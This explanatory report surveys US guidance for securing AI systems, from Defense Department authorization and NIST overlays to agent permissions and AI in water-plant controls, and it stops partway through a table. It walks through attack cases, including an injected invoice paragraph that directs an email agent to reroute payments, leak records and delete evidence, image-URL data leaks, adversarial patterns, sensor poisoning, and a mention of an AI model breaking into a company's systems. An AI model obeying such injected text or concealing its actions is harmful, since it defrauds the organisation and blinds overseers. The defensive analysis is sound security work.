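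The row does not show which threat the control addresses. For the development stage, the department groups four threats (poisoning, unauthorized access, bad configuration and theft of training data) and responds with two general paragraphs, one on securing the training environment and one on monitoring training. It then lists about 200 controls and enhancements, 34 of them about general engineering principles. A small team with time to implement 20 of these well can't tell from the table which 20 would protect best against poisoning.

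The deployment table has about 120 entries but leaves out SI-7 and all the audit controls, including AU-6. This is strange, because an intruder can replace the weights on a server long after development ends. The standard controls for a system with the Army's ratings should still include SI-7 and AU-6, but a team that used the deployment table as its checklist might never check the weights again.

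The department lets teams choose the controls in the tables that are appropriate and feasible, provided they document any departures from the system's required controls in its security plan, where the official can see them.

### When a flaw can't be fixed in time

Suppose a scan finds a high-severity flaw in the software library that opens image files. An attacker who got a specially made image into the system could run commands on the server. A corrected library exists, but the classifier doesn't work with it, and the company needs 90 days to adapt. It can't rush the last step, retesting the model, which the department tells teams to do after such a fix. A new library might decode images slightly differently and change the model's answers.

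The official can either refuse to authorize the system or approve it and justify the decision in a plan of action and milestones, the formal list of a system's unfixed weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. The justification must describe the remaining risks.

If the official refuses, analysts spend another 90 days searching the footage by eye and probably miss some vehicles. If the official approves, the danger depends mostly on who can get an image into the system. An attacker has to take over a drone or break into the encrypted link if the only images come from Army drones, but almost anyone could attempt an attack if analysts can also upload pictures they receive by email.

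A sensible official might therefore approve the system for drone footage only, block the server from making outside connections and set the authorization to expire after 90 days. The department already uses a limited approval, called an "Authorization to Operate with Conditions", for systems that skipped steps or have little supporting evidence. The expiry date matters because an Army unit will soon depend on the classifier, and an official who chooses a shutoff date later will be under pressure to keep postponing it.

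Suppose testers also find that a patterned sheet hides a truck from the classifier in 60% of attempts. The scan doesn't report this because it looks for known software flaws. The team has to include its test results in the package. The guide says performance should inform officials' decisions, but also that officials "are not responsible for model performance". An official could therefore treat the failure as a performance problem and leave it to somebody else, which would be a mistake because an enemy can cause it deliberately.

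The team should list the sheet alongside the library flaw, but may never be able to take the sheet off the list. The department tells teams to track unresolved risks until they close them, which works for a library flaw that a patch can fix. But nobody knows how to make a vision model fully resistant to altered inputs. For weaknesses like this, the official needs a permanent limit on use, such as a rule that the Army never treats a road as empty just because the classifier found nothing.

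### What the guide leaves to others

The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though the department wants owners to use it when they upgrade a system and in their annual reviews of its controls. It leaves out "zero trust" networks and most of the special rules for highly classified intelligence.

The department acknowledges that it has no single standard for how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same package. This complicates *reciprocity*, in which one part of the department reuses another's evidence. The Navy could reuse the Army's package, but its official would have to check how well results from tests over desert roads apply to ships in a harbor.

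For model performance, the Department of Defense refers owners to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of resources from its Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office. The toolkit is supposed to help owners decide who is responsible for retraining a model, what to ask suppliers and how to monitor the model in use. But the department expected that the office and system owners would still have to set the performance thresholds and the frequency of checks. So an owner who consults both documents may still not know how many missed vehicles should trigger a response.

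For generative AI, the department cites an interim memo from October 2023 and guidelines from July 2024. It does not mention a separate generative AI toolkit, although the Action Plan asked it to keep refining its toolkits for both kinds of AI. The 2025 guide still cites the Responsible AI Toolkit of September 2023.

The policy behind that toolkit has since changed. In January 2026 the department redefined "responsible AI" in a new strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense One (2026) reported. The strategy rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and gave officials 180 days to put language permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It is unclear whether the department has revised the toolkits to match. The new definition doesn't reduce the need for security tests, but owners can't safely assume that the 2023 advice on responsible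 AI is still current.

CDAO also offers simpler help in *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a web page of questions for units that want to adopt AI. One question is who the authorizing official is, which is the right place to start because that person decides what evidence will be enough. The page's first link is to the risk framework from the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

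### The 2025 risk management construct

The tailoring guide adapts the department's Risk Management Framework, the seven-step process it uses for all its systems. Two months after the revised guide came out, the Department of War announced a replacement for the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department said the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes", which left systems vulnerable and slowed the delivery of new ones. The new construct has five phases and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and reuse of earlier assessments. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, matches the phases to the old steps.

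| New phase | Old steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | The team plans security into the system |
| Build | Implement | Engineers carry out the design as the system reaches its first operational use |
| Test | Assess | Testers validate and stress the system before full use |
| Onboard | Authorize | Automated monitoring starts at deployment |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff use live dashboards and alerts to find and answer threats |

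All seven steps remain, so what mainly changes is how often staff carry them out and how much of the work is automated. In July 2026 the Department of War's online library still listed the old framework's instruction, along with the AI tailoring guide. An AI team therefore has to follow a guide written for the old steps while its managers use the new phase names.

More frequent checks should suit AI, since an ATO can last for years while a team retrains its model every month. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, which it presents as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. The Defense Department also offers a "continuous ATO", which depends on constant monitoring and active defense instead of periodic reviews. When it revised the guide, however, it had not yet decided what an AI system must do to earn one.

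Automation helps most with checks that have a clear answer. A program can confirm every hour that the classifier's weights still match the approved hash, but no program can reliably confirm that those weights contain no backdoor. A live dashboard could therefore show no problems for years while the model had a backdoor.

### The 30-day target for new models

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a strategy that puts much more weight on speed. It requires the department to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists ATOs, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to progress. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could apparently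 waive the instruction behind the ATO process, because it is department policy, but not the federal information security law.

Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as slow authorizations as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Counting delay as a risk corrects for a bias toward delay. An authorizing official will probably be blamed for approving a system that an enemy then hacks, but not for delaying a useful system for a year, even if soldiers die because analysts missed a vehicle that the model would have found.

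Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, made the broader claim in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Slow approval also creates security problems. If a model waits a year for approval, attackers have had a year to study it, and staff who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one.

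The case for caution is that 30 days leaves little time to learn how a new model fails. A rushed team would mostly have to rely on existing attacks. In the government's January 2025 tests, these were much less effective than attacks designed for the model. Reflection's bug bounty alone took three weeks, and a team would then need time to fix whatever it found. The public red-teaming competition showed that newer models aren't reliably safer.

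The target also affects vendors. The strategy makes quick deployment a "primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). A vendor that asked for two more months of security testing could lose the sale to one that didn't.

In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) orders its components to maintain catalogs of their data, system interfaces and access methods at every level of classification. The catalogs would help developers find training data, but they would also be very useful to an intruder, and the tailoring guide warns about the risks of bringing information together.

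On paper, speed and the tailoring guide conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. A new model on an authorized platform typically needs only the Assess Only process, so the department doesn't have to complete a full ATO in 30 days. This could work on GenAI.mil, which the department launched in December 2025 to offer commercial models to its 3 million personnel. The department could run a prepared set of attacks on the day a vendor releases a model, approve the model for drafting routine documents within the month, and withhold targeting data from it until a red team has finished testing.

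The strategy gives the board the same power to waive redundant forms and attack tests. Dropping a redundant form would not weaken security, but without the attack tests, the official would have to accept a risk that nobody had measured.

### NIST's control overlays

Civilian agencies follow similar steps, using NIST's catalogue of controls and a baseline, or standard starting set, for each level of harm. An *overlay* adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system by adding controls or explaining how to apply them. NIST began a series of overlays for AI in 2025 and renamed it on October 20, 2026, after Trump's order on terminology. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

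NIST's work on the overlays is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an outline instead, and planned to release drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June. In late October 2026, that outline was still the newest draft on the project's page. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

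The outline still shows how the overlays will differ from the defense guide. NIST (2026) assumes that an agency already applies the moderate baseline, and adds only what AI requires. It lists about 60 candidate controls for predictive AI and works through 11 of them as examples. For each example, it gives the stage of the model's life at which the control applies, advice on applying it to AI, and the matching attacks in the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. A team worried about poisoning could look up the relevant controls directly, which the defense tables don't allow.

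The advice is also more specific. For the control on vulnerability scanning, NIST recommends a scan at deployment and after every significant change to the model. For impact analysis, it warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behavior. Under the control on quality metrics, an agency is expected not to deploy a model that falls short of the agency's own measures, including resistance to known attacks. Using that control would make it harder for an official to dismiss the patterned sheet as a performance problem.

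NIST asked for comments on the moderate baseline, which may be too weak for a model that helps to run a dam. The overlay for agents comes last in the planned order, although agents can do the most damage. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft edition of the attack catalogue focused on attacks on agents, with comments due by December 18. NIST may therefore have to update the references in the overlays before finishing them.

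### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project, the Cyber AI Profile (since renamed the Cyber SI Profile), is broader and less technical. On December 16, 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (NIST, 2025), which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes that many companies already use. One outcome is that an organization keeps an inventory of its software. In a profile, NIST can explain that an AI user's inventory should also include models and datasets.

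The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with a full public draft in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

| | Defense tailoring guide | NIST overlays | Cyber AI Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
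| Status in late 2026 | In use since 2024, revised in 2025 | Outline of one overlay | Preliminary draft |
| Main users | Defense Department system owners and officials | Agencies and others that use NIST's controls | Any organization |
| What it provides | Authorization steps and lists of controls | Detailed advice on selected controls | Security outcomes and priorities |
| Link from controls to attacks | By stage only | Control by control | Not its purpose |

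None of the three documents is binding in itself, but the profile could still have the widest influence. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggested that regulators and plaintiffs might come to treat the profile as a "de facto benchmark" for whether an organization took reasonable care. A water utility that will never need an ATO could therefore have to explain to a court why it ignored the profile.

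The benefits agency can't wait for any of this if it wants its claims summarizer in 2026. The generative AI overlay it needs has no public draft. Its authorizing official could apply NIST's ordinary baseline to the servers and use the Defense Department's method for the model, asking for a separate file of evidence on the model's origin, hashes and test results. The team could then use NIST's attack catalogue to check whether its chosen controls address prompt injection, the attack a claimant is most likely to try.

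## Deploying a model and limiting what AI agents can do

Once an official has authorized the benefits agency's claims summarizer, staff have to install it on the agency's network. The main US guidance for this stage is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of four allied countries helped write. NSA (2024) announced it as guidance for defense contractors and owners of national security systems, but most of it suits any organization that runs someone else's model on its own servers or in a private cloud.

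The advice is still useful against stolen passwords, copied files and tampered updates, but it doesn't mention AI agents. In 2026 CISA, the NSA and their allies published separate guidance on agents. It focuses less on blocking hostile messages and more on limiting what an agent can do after one gets through.

### Installing the model

| Step | Main advice | Attack it hinders | What a reviewer could ask to see |
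|---|---|---|---|
| Agree who is responsible | Put the organization's head of cybersecurity in charge of the AI system's security too, and get a threat model from the developer | Attacks on a server that nobody patches because two teams each leave it to the other | The person's name, the threat model and the security terms in the contract |
| Map the boundary | Protect the points where the AI system meets the rest of the network | An intruder who moves from the model's server to the claims database, or the reverse | A diagram of every connection, and firewall rules that match it |
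| Harden the host | Run the model in a locked-down environment, allow only listed connections, and install patches | Known software flaws and malicious code in model files | Patch records, and a live attempt to reach an outside address from the model's server |
| Restrict and log access | Separate users from administrators, require logins that resist phishing, and record inputs, outputs and errors | Stolen passwords, dishonest staff, and repeated queries meant to copy or fool the model | A list of accounts, and the log entry for a query the reviewer has just sent |
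| Protect the weights | Isolate the weights and require two people to approve access | Theft or replacement of the weights | Proof that one administrator can't open the store alone |
| Plan updates and rollback | Fully test each new version and keep protected copies of old ones | A tampered or faulty update | A timed return to the previous version |

The first step prevents a common failure. If the claims division buys its own server for the summarizer, the IT department may not know that the server exists, in which case nobody will patch it. The threat model is the developer's account of who might attack the system and how. The benefits agency downloaded a free model, so it probably has no developer to ask and will have to write the threat model itself.

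To map the boundary, the agency lists the connections the summarizer needs. The summarizer only has to receive claims from one system and return summaries to it, so the firewall can block everything else, including the internet. A reviewer should ask about connections that people tend to leave off the diagram, such as a contractor's remote maintenance link or a tool that sends logs to an outside company.

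NSA recommends running the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and connections its owner allows. If a model file contains hidden code that tries to contact an attacker, a firewall blocks the connection.

Access logs help the agency detect attackers who query the model repeatedly to find an input that fools it, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries. If an employee normally summarizes 40 claims a day, an account that submits 1,000 in an afternoon is easy to spot. An attacker could instead stay at 40 a day and reach 1,000 in 25 days, so the agency should also look for inputs that are nearly identical. The logs will contain claimants' medical details, which makes them as sensitive as the claims, so the agency should encrypt them. It should also keep a backup that nobody can alter, so that an intruder can't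 erase the evidence.

#### Weights in use

Encryption protects the weights if a thief steals a disk. NSA suggests keeping the decryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. But the server has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server may then be able to copy them. For a model in use, the advice is mostly to limit what the interfaces reveal, turn off unneeded hardware connections, and guard against *side channels*, which are leaks through signals such as power use.

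The owner could add *confidential computing*, in which the processor keeps the memory encrypted and a separate service releases the key only after the hardware proves what software it is running. This helps protect against a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, but not against a flaw in the approved software, because that software can read the decrypted weights.

A cap on outgoing traffic is a simpler defense against model theft. An intruder could send out a 16-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes. A cap of one megabit per second would stretch that to around 36 hours, which gives staff a chance to notice. Summaries are short text, so the cap wouldn't slow the agency's work.

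How much an organization should spend on keeping a model's weights secret depends on the model. Anyone can download the benefits agency's model, so a thief gains little unless the agency has trained it further on claimants' records. The agency should worry more about somebody replacing the weights. The drone company has more to lose from theft, because an enemy with its classifier's weights could test patterned sheets against an exact copy until it found one that hid a truck from the classifier.

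#### Updates and rollback

NSA advises organizations to fully evaluate a new version of a model for accuracy, performance and security before switching to it. They should also keep a hash and an encrypted copy of every release, so that staff can quickly return to the last version known to work.

A rollback can fail if the claims software has changed and no longer works with the old model, or if somebody destroyed the old copy's key during the secure deletion that NSA also recommends. The old version may also contain the same backdoor as the new one. A reviewer should therefore watch staff carry out a rollback instead of reading the plan. Restoring the old model doesn't correct the summaries that the faulty model wrote, so the agency needs logs that show which claims the faulty model handled.

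### What has dated since 2024

The allied agencies still listed the 2024 guidance among their resources in May 2026. Its advice on ordinary security is still sound, but a few parts are out of date. It tells operators to use AI-specific scanners "if and when available", and several now exist, though they are unreliable. It also refers to numbered goals in an early edition of CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which is now at version 2.0.

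A bigger problem is that the 2024 guidance excludes organizations that use AI systems deployed by others, such as a water utility that subscribes to a commercial chatbot. The utility can't harden the vendor's server or protect the model's weights, but it still decides which documents and accounts the chatbot can access.

The threat has also grown, because AI models can now break into real companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The 2024 guidance told operators to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. Operators now have a stronger reason to follow that advice and to put as much effort into detecting intruders as into keeping them out.

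### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a clerk searches a database for a claimant, a well-written program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, then sends the name separately. If a claimant has entered a command in the name field, such as one to delete every record, the database searches for that text as a name instead of running it.

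A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It takes in the agency's instructions, the clerk's request and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and calculates its answer from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the agency's instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and an attacker can search for wording that defeats it.

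More training can make such wording harder to find, but it can't remove the overlap between instructions and data in ordinary work. Suppose an email says, "Please send the March report to our new address." If the clerk asked for a summary, the agent should only report that request, but if the clerk asked it to deal with the day's requests, it may need to send the report. The right response depends on who really sent the email and what the clerk wants, and the email's wording isn't enough to determine either. A filter that blocked every email containing a request would block much of the agency's mail.

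### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The 2024 guidance mentions prompt injection once, as an example of hostile input that operators can reduce by checking and cleaning what they send to the model. This works for tricks with a recognizable form, such as white text on a white background, which a filter can strip out. It is much less reliable against an ordinary sentence with a hostile purpose, and attackers adapt, as the government's January 2025 hijacking tests showed.

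The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the newer guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30. The agencies still recommend filters, but say that strong input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

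Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. An agency could write "never make a payment without approval" into an agent's instructions, but an injected message that overrides the other instructions can override that one too. A payment system that rejects unapproved payments will reject them even if an attacker has deceived the agent. The guidance recommends both written "do-not-do" rules and limits that agents cannot override, but it should have made clear that these limits are far stronger than written rules.

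#### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger of excess access with the example of a procurement agent that has broad access to an organization's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. Security engineers call the agent a "confused deputy" because an attacker who lacks authority uses the agent's.

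In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Narrower file access would have prevented this, as would a rule that the agent can never do more for a person than that person could do alone. The agencies also advise keeping agents from writing to logs and from changing their own permissions.

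The guidance recommends checking an agent's permissions on every request and using credentials that expire when the task ends. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker who later takes over the agent can use permissions it no longer needs.

The document contains more than 100 recommendations and gives a small organization little help in deciding which to do first. Some also provide less protection than they appear to, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy. That check may catch careless attacks, but attacks often work on more than one model, so if both agents read the same hostile message, it may deceive both. A simple program that rejects any payment to an unfamiliar bank account doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't interpret text.

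The agencies also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out most email agents, since almost any official's inbox contains something sensitive. Yet much of the guidance is about controlling agents in high-stakes work. That detailed advice matters more, because organizations will probably use it and ignore the blanket restriction.

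#### Separate identities

The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that this has become common. If Alice's agent pays a false invoice with Alice's login, the records show that Alice paid it. Investigators can't tell whether she did it herself, and the agency can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers.

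NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log can then show that Alice's agent made a payment on her behalf. NIST also warns against permanent access keys, which work for anyone who gets them and often sit unprotected in settings files and logs. A better credential might let one agent read one mailbox for ten minutes. With a further safeguard called *proof of possession*, the agent must show that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

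These measures make impersonation harder and investigations easier. They don't stop prompt injection, because a manipulated agent still has a genuine identity and uses its own valid permissions. If an agent has full access to payments, verifying its identity mainly helps the agency trace a loss afterward.

NIST is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project. It also asked for views on controls against prompt injection, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST also has not published a draft of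 its planned security controls for agents, so for now an agency has to combine the joint guidance with general standards for logins and access.

#### Human approval

The joint guidance calls for a person to approve any action that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could trick the agent into classifying a payment as routine.

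Requiring people to approve an agent's actions works only if they read what they approve. NIST compares the problem to an attack on logins in which criminals send so many requests to a victim's phone that the victim eventually taps "yes". An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its user to approve requests without reading them. A clerk can't investigate 200 requests a day, but could check three payments properly.

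The approval screen should also use facts from a source other than the agent. A deceived agent might describe a transfer as "March invoice, regular supplier," so the clerk needs to see the amount and account number recorded by the payment system, and whether the agency has paid that account before.

NIST also mentions reducing the number of approval requests by having the user approve a "flight plan" of the agent's actions. If the user approves the plan before the agent reads any outside material, and separate software blocks any action outside the plan, an injected message can't add a step. It could still corrupt an allowed step, for example by changing what a reply says.

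### Private data, untrusted content and outward channels

An agent can leak secrets to an outsider when it has access to private data, reads material that outsiders can write, and has some way to send information out. Stanfield IT's *AI Agent Security Risks*, a guide from a company that sells IT services, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The reasoning is sound, because removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. An agent that never reads outside material can't receive the outsider's instructions, one without private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that can't send information out can't pass the data on.

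An AI agent can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to write a draft containing a web image. When somebody opens the draft, the mail program fetches the image from the address the agent wrote. If that address points to an attacker's server and includes a claimant's Social Security number, the server receives the number even though nobody sent the email. Web searches and calendar invitations can also carry data out.

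An agency that needs all three can divide the work between separate roles, such as the "Reader" and "Actuator" that the joint guidance suggests. A reader could open invoices from outside but have no access to other records or tools. It would pass on only an invoice number, a date and an amount, and an ordinary program would check the format of each before the actuator used it. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but couldn't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only digits. If the reader passed on a written summary instead, the summary could include the attacker's instructions.

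This separation prevents leaks, but an agent with no outward channel can still delete files or write a misleading summary. The agent therefore also needs limited permissions.

### An email agent with and without payment access

Suppose the benefits agency wants an agent to help a clerk who handles suppliers' invoices. Giving an agent safe access to an email account is hard because the account holds private records, anyone can write to it, and its purpose is to send messages.

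One version of the agent uses the clerk's login. It can read, send and delete anything in the mailbox, change suppliers' bank details, and make payments of up to $25,000 each. The agency checks its payments every evening, and the agent could make 40 before that check. The other version can only read the conversation the clerk has opened and save a reply as a plain-text draft.

An attacker sends an invoice with an extra paragraph instructing the agent to replace several suppliers' bank details with the attacker's, pay those suppliers, forward any message that contains personal records, and then delete the evidence.

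| | Full access | Drafting only |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The clerk's | Its own, for one conversation at a time |
| Worst direct result | 40 false payments, worth $1 million; private records sent outside; messages deleted | A false or indiscreet draft |
| What a person must do before harm occurs | Nothing | Send the draft or act on it |
| What the logs show | The clerk made the payments | The agent wrote a draft, and the clerk sent it |

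If the agent has full access, the money may be gone before anyone checks, and the agency can't recall the private records. The agent could also send the same hostile paragraph to other offices from the clerk's real address. If those offices use similar agents, the attack could spread without anyone opening a suspicious attachment.

The drafting version can still cause harm. It might write a note confirming the attacker's new bank details, and a busy clerk might send it and update the payment system by hand. The agency could then lose $25,000 on the next invoice. The draft might also include an internal comment that a colleague had added to the conversation. But these failures require a person to make a mistake, much as ordinary invoice fraud does, and the usual defense still works. The clerk should phone the supplier, on a number the agency already had, before changing any bank details.

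What the drafting agent can read matters as much as whether it can send email. If it could search all the clerk's mail, a single draft could contain hundreds of private records, and the clerk would release them by sending it without checking.

The full version saves the time the clerk would spend checking drafts. If the clerk handles 100 emails a day and checks each draft for 30 seconds, that is 50 minutes a day, or about 208 hours over 250 working days. At $60 an hour, the savings are $12,500 a year. A 1.25% annual chance of losing $1 million would cancel them, even if the stolen records cost nothing. The most resistant model in the public competition failed in 0.5% of attempts, and at that rate three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success above 1.25%. Real attackers usually know less about an agent than the competitors did, and newer models may resist better,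 but the agency would need very strong evidence of both to justify the full version.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organizations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. A reasonable next step for this office would be to let the agent prepare payments to bank accounts already on file, for the clerk to approve in the payment system. An injected message could then at worst lead the clerk to pay a real supplier the wrong amount, and the agency would have a good chance of getting the money back.

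## Adding AI to industrial control systems

Advice written for office systems needs changes before it suits operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, because OT errors can cause physical damage. A benefits agency may be able to recover money that an email agent pays to the wrong supplier, but if a model that runs a pump bursts a water main, restoring an earlier version of the model won't repair the pipe. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft with new material on water systems, covers OT from factory controllers to transport systems and addresses its special performance, reliability and safety needs.

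Engineers at water plants usually put safety first, then keeping the service running, and secrecy last. An office that suspects a break-in can disconnect a server while staff investigate, but a water plant that disconnected its controllers might lose control of its chlorine dose. A stranger who learns how full a water tank is does little harm, but one who can falsify the reading may make the tank overflow or run dry.

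A utility may keep an industrial controller for 20 years, long after its maker has stopped issuing patches. While patches are still available, the utility may have to stop a pump to install them. Old controllers often can't run a model or produce data in a format that a model can use. A control system may also have to close a valve within one second, much less than the ten seconds a clerk can wait for a chatbot.

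### The four principles

The main US guidance on adding AI to industrial control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber agency, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. It is voluntary and mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

| Principle | What owners should do | What owners should expect of vendors |
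|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how it fails, settle who is responsible for what, and keep staff able to run the plant by hand | A system that is secure by design |
| Consider AI use in OT | Compare AI with simpler tools, protect operating data, and check that the system works with old equipment | Details of every AI feature, a bill of materials, and a way to turn the AI off |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign duties, run audits, and test away from live equipment first | Evidence of their own audits and tests |
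| Embed oversight and fail-safes | Log inputs and outputs, set safe limits, involve people in critical decisions, and plan for failure | Regular reviews of how the AI is performing |

The demands on vendors matter because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. A utility that replaces a worn-out controller could therefore acquire both AI and a new route for intruders. CISA tells owners to ask whether the product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to specify in the contract when they can switch off AI features. Vendors should also warn customers if they find signs that the AI can produce improper advice. This goes further than ordinary notices about software flaws, because a model can produce dangerous advice even when its code has no flaws.

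CISA's firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent information that sounds true. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so a model could give different advice from the same readings.

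This position appears in a table of risks, and CISA doesn't define a safety decision or say whether advice counts as one. But CISA lists giving false information to decision makers as a danger, so a utility should probably treat a chatbot's safety advice almost as cautiously as direct control. CISA is less strict about other kinds of AI. It tells owners to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, which could still allow a small model to act on its own when it has to respond faster than a person could.

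### Five choices, in order

Suppose the city water utility wants to use a model to schedule its pumps. The utility can turn the principles into five choices, and an early choice may make the later ones unnecessary.

#### Is AI needed?

CISA advises owners to check whether an established tool would do the job before they consider AI. *AI Guardrails #2*, a paper from the engineering consultancy West Yost, describes AI offers with promised savings of 20–30% on pumping energy costs. A utility that spends $200,000 a year on this energy would save $40,000 to $60,000. But if an ordinary timer that fills the tank at night, when power is cheap, would save 15%, or $30,000, AI would add only $10,000 to $30,000. The utility would have to pay for the software and its security out of that additional saving.

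CISA's worked example, a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is weaker than its advice. The example sets targets, such as 25% less downtime, but doesn't compare the model with a simpler method. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early, and it omits the worse risk that the model could miss a generator that is about to fail.

#### Where may it sit?

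Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

| Level | What is there | AI uses that CISA describes | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Supplying data to models | Pressure sensors and pumps |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state | The controller that sets pump pressure |
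| 2 | Local supervision | Early warnings of equipment faults | The operator's control screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators | The database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, agents and analysis of exported data | Billing, email and planning |

CISA describes where AI typically sits but does not set a limit for each level. A sensible rule is to put a model at the highest level where it still works, because mistakes near the equipment take effect faster. For example, a pump schedule changes about once an hour, so a model that sets it can run on the business network.

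#### Which way may data flow?

CISA prefers systems that push data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. The strictest version is a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. A small utility could instead have its database send out a file every hour and set the firewall to refuse incoming connections. This is cheaper but less secure, because an intruder might change the firewall's settings.

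This advice conflicts with another CISA suggestion, to show the AI's performance on the operator's existing control screens. Those screens are inside the control network, so the information would have to travel back in. A second screen on the desk is less convenient but keeps the flow one-way. The utility also has to protect the data after it leaves, because network diagrams and years of readings collected in one place would help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

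#### Who approves its outputs?

CISA suggests sending recommendations from models that only give advice through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It urges caution with models that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. For these models, it recommends safety thresholds or independent sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong.

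#### What takes over when it fails?

CISA says every process that uses AI needs a way to go back to traditional automation or manual control. It also tells owners to decide in advance how badly the AI can perform before they switch. The water utility should therefore keep its old timer schedule in the pump controller and practice switching back to it.

Returning to full manual control would be much harder. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, and isn't specific to AI. But a utility that can't operate manually for more than two days has a strong reason to keep its simpler automation working.

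### A poisoned sensor in two designs

The utility's pumps push water through old mains to the far end of town, where the pressure should be 55 pounds per square inch (psi). At night the water loses 10 psi on the way, so the right setting at the pump station is 65 psi. The pumps can go higher, but the mains start to break at about 95 psi.

The model retrains every week on recent readings. CISA recommends refining models with new operating data, which keeps this model accurate as demand changes but also gives an attacker a way to poison it. The attacker takes over the pressure sensor at the far end and makes it read 5 psi too low in the first week, 10 psi too low in the second, and so on. Each retraining fits the model to a larger pressure loss in the pipes, so the model raises the setting to compensate.

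| Week | Sensor error (psi) | Model's setting (psi) | True far-end pressure (psi) | Reported far-end pressure (psi) |
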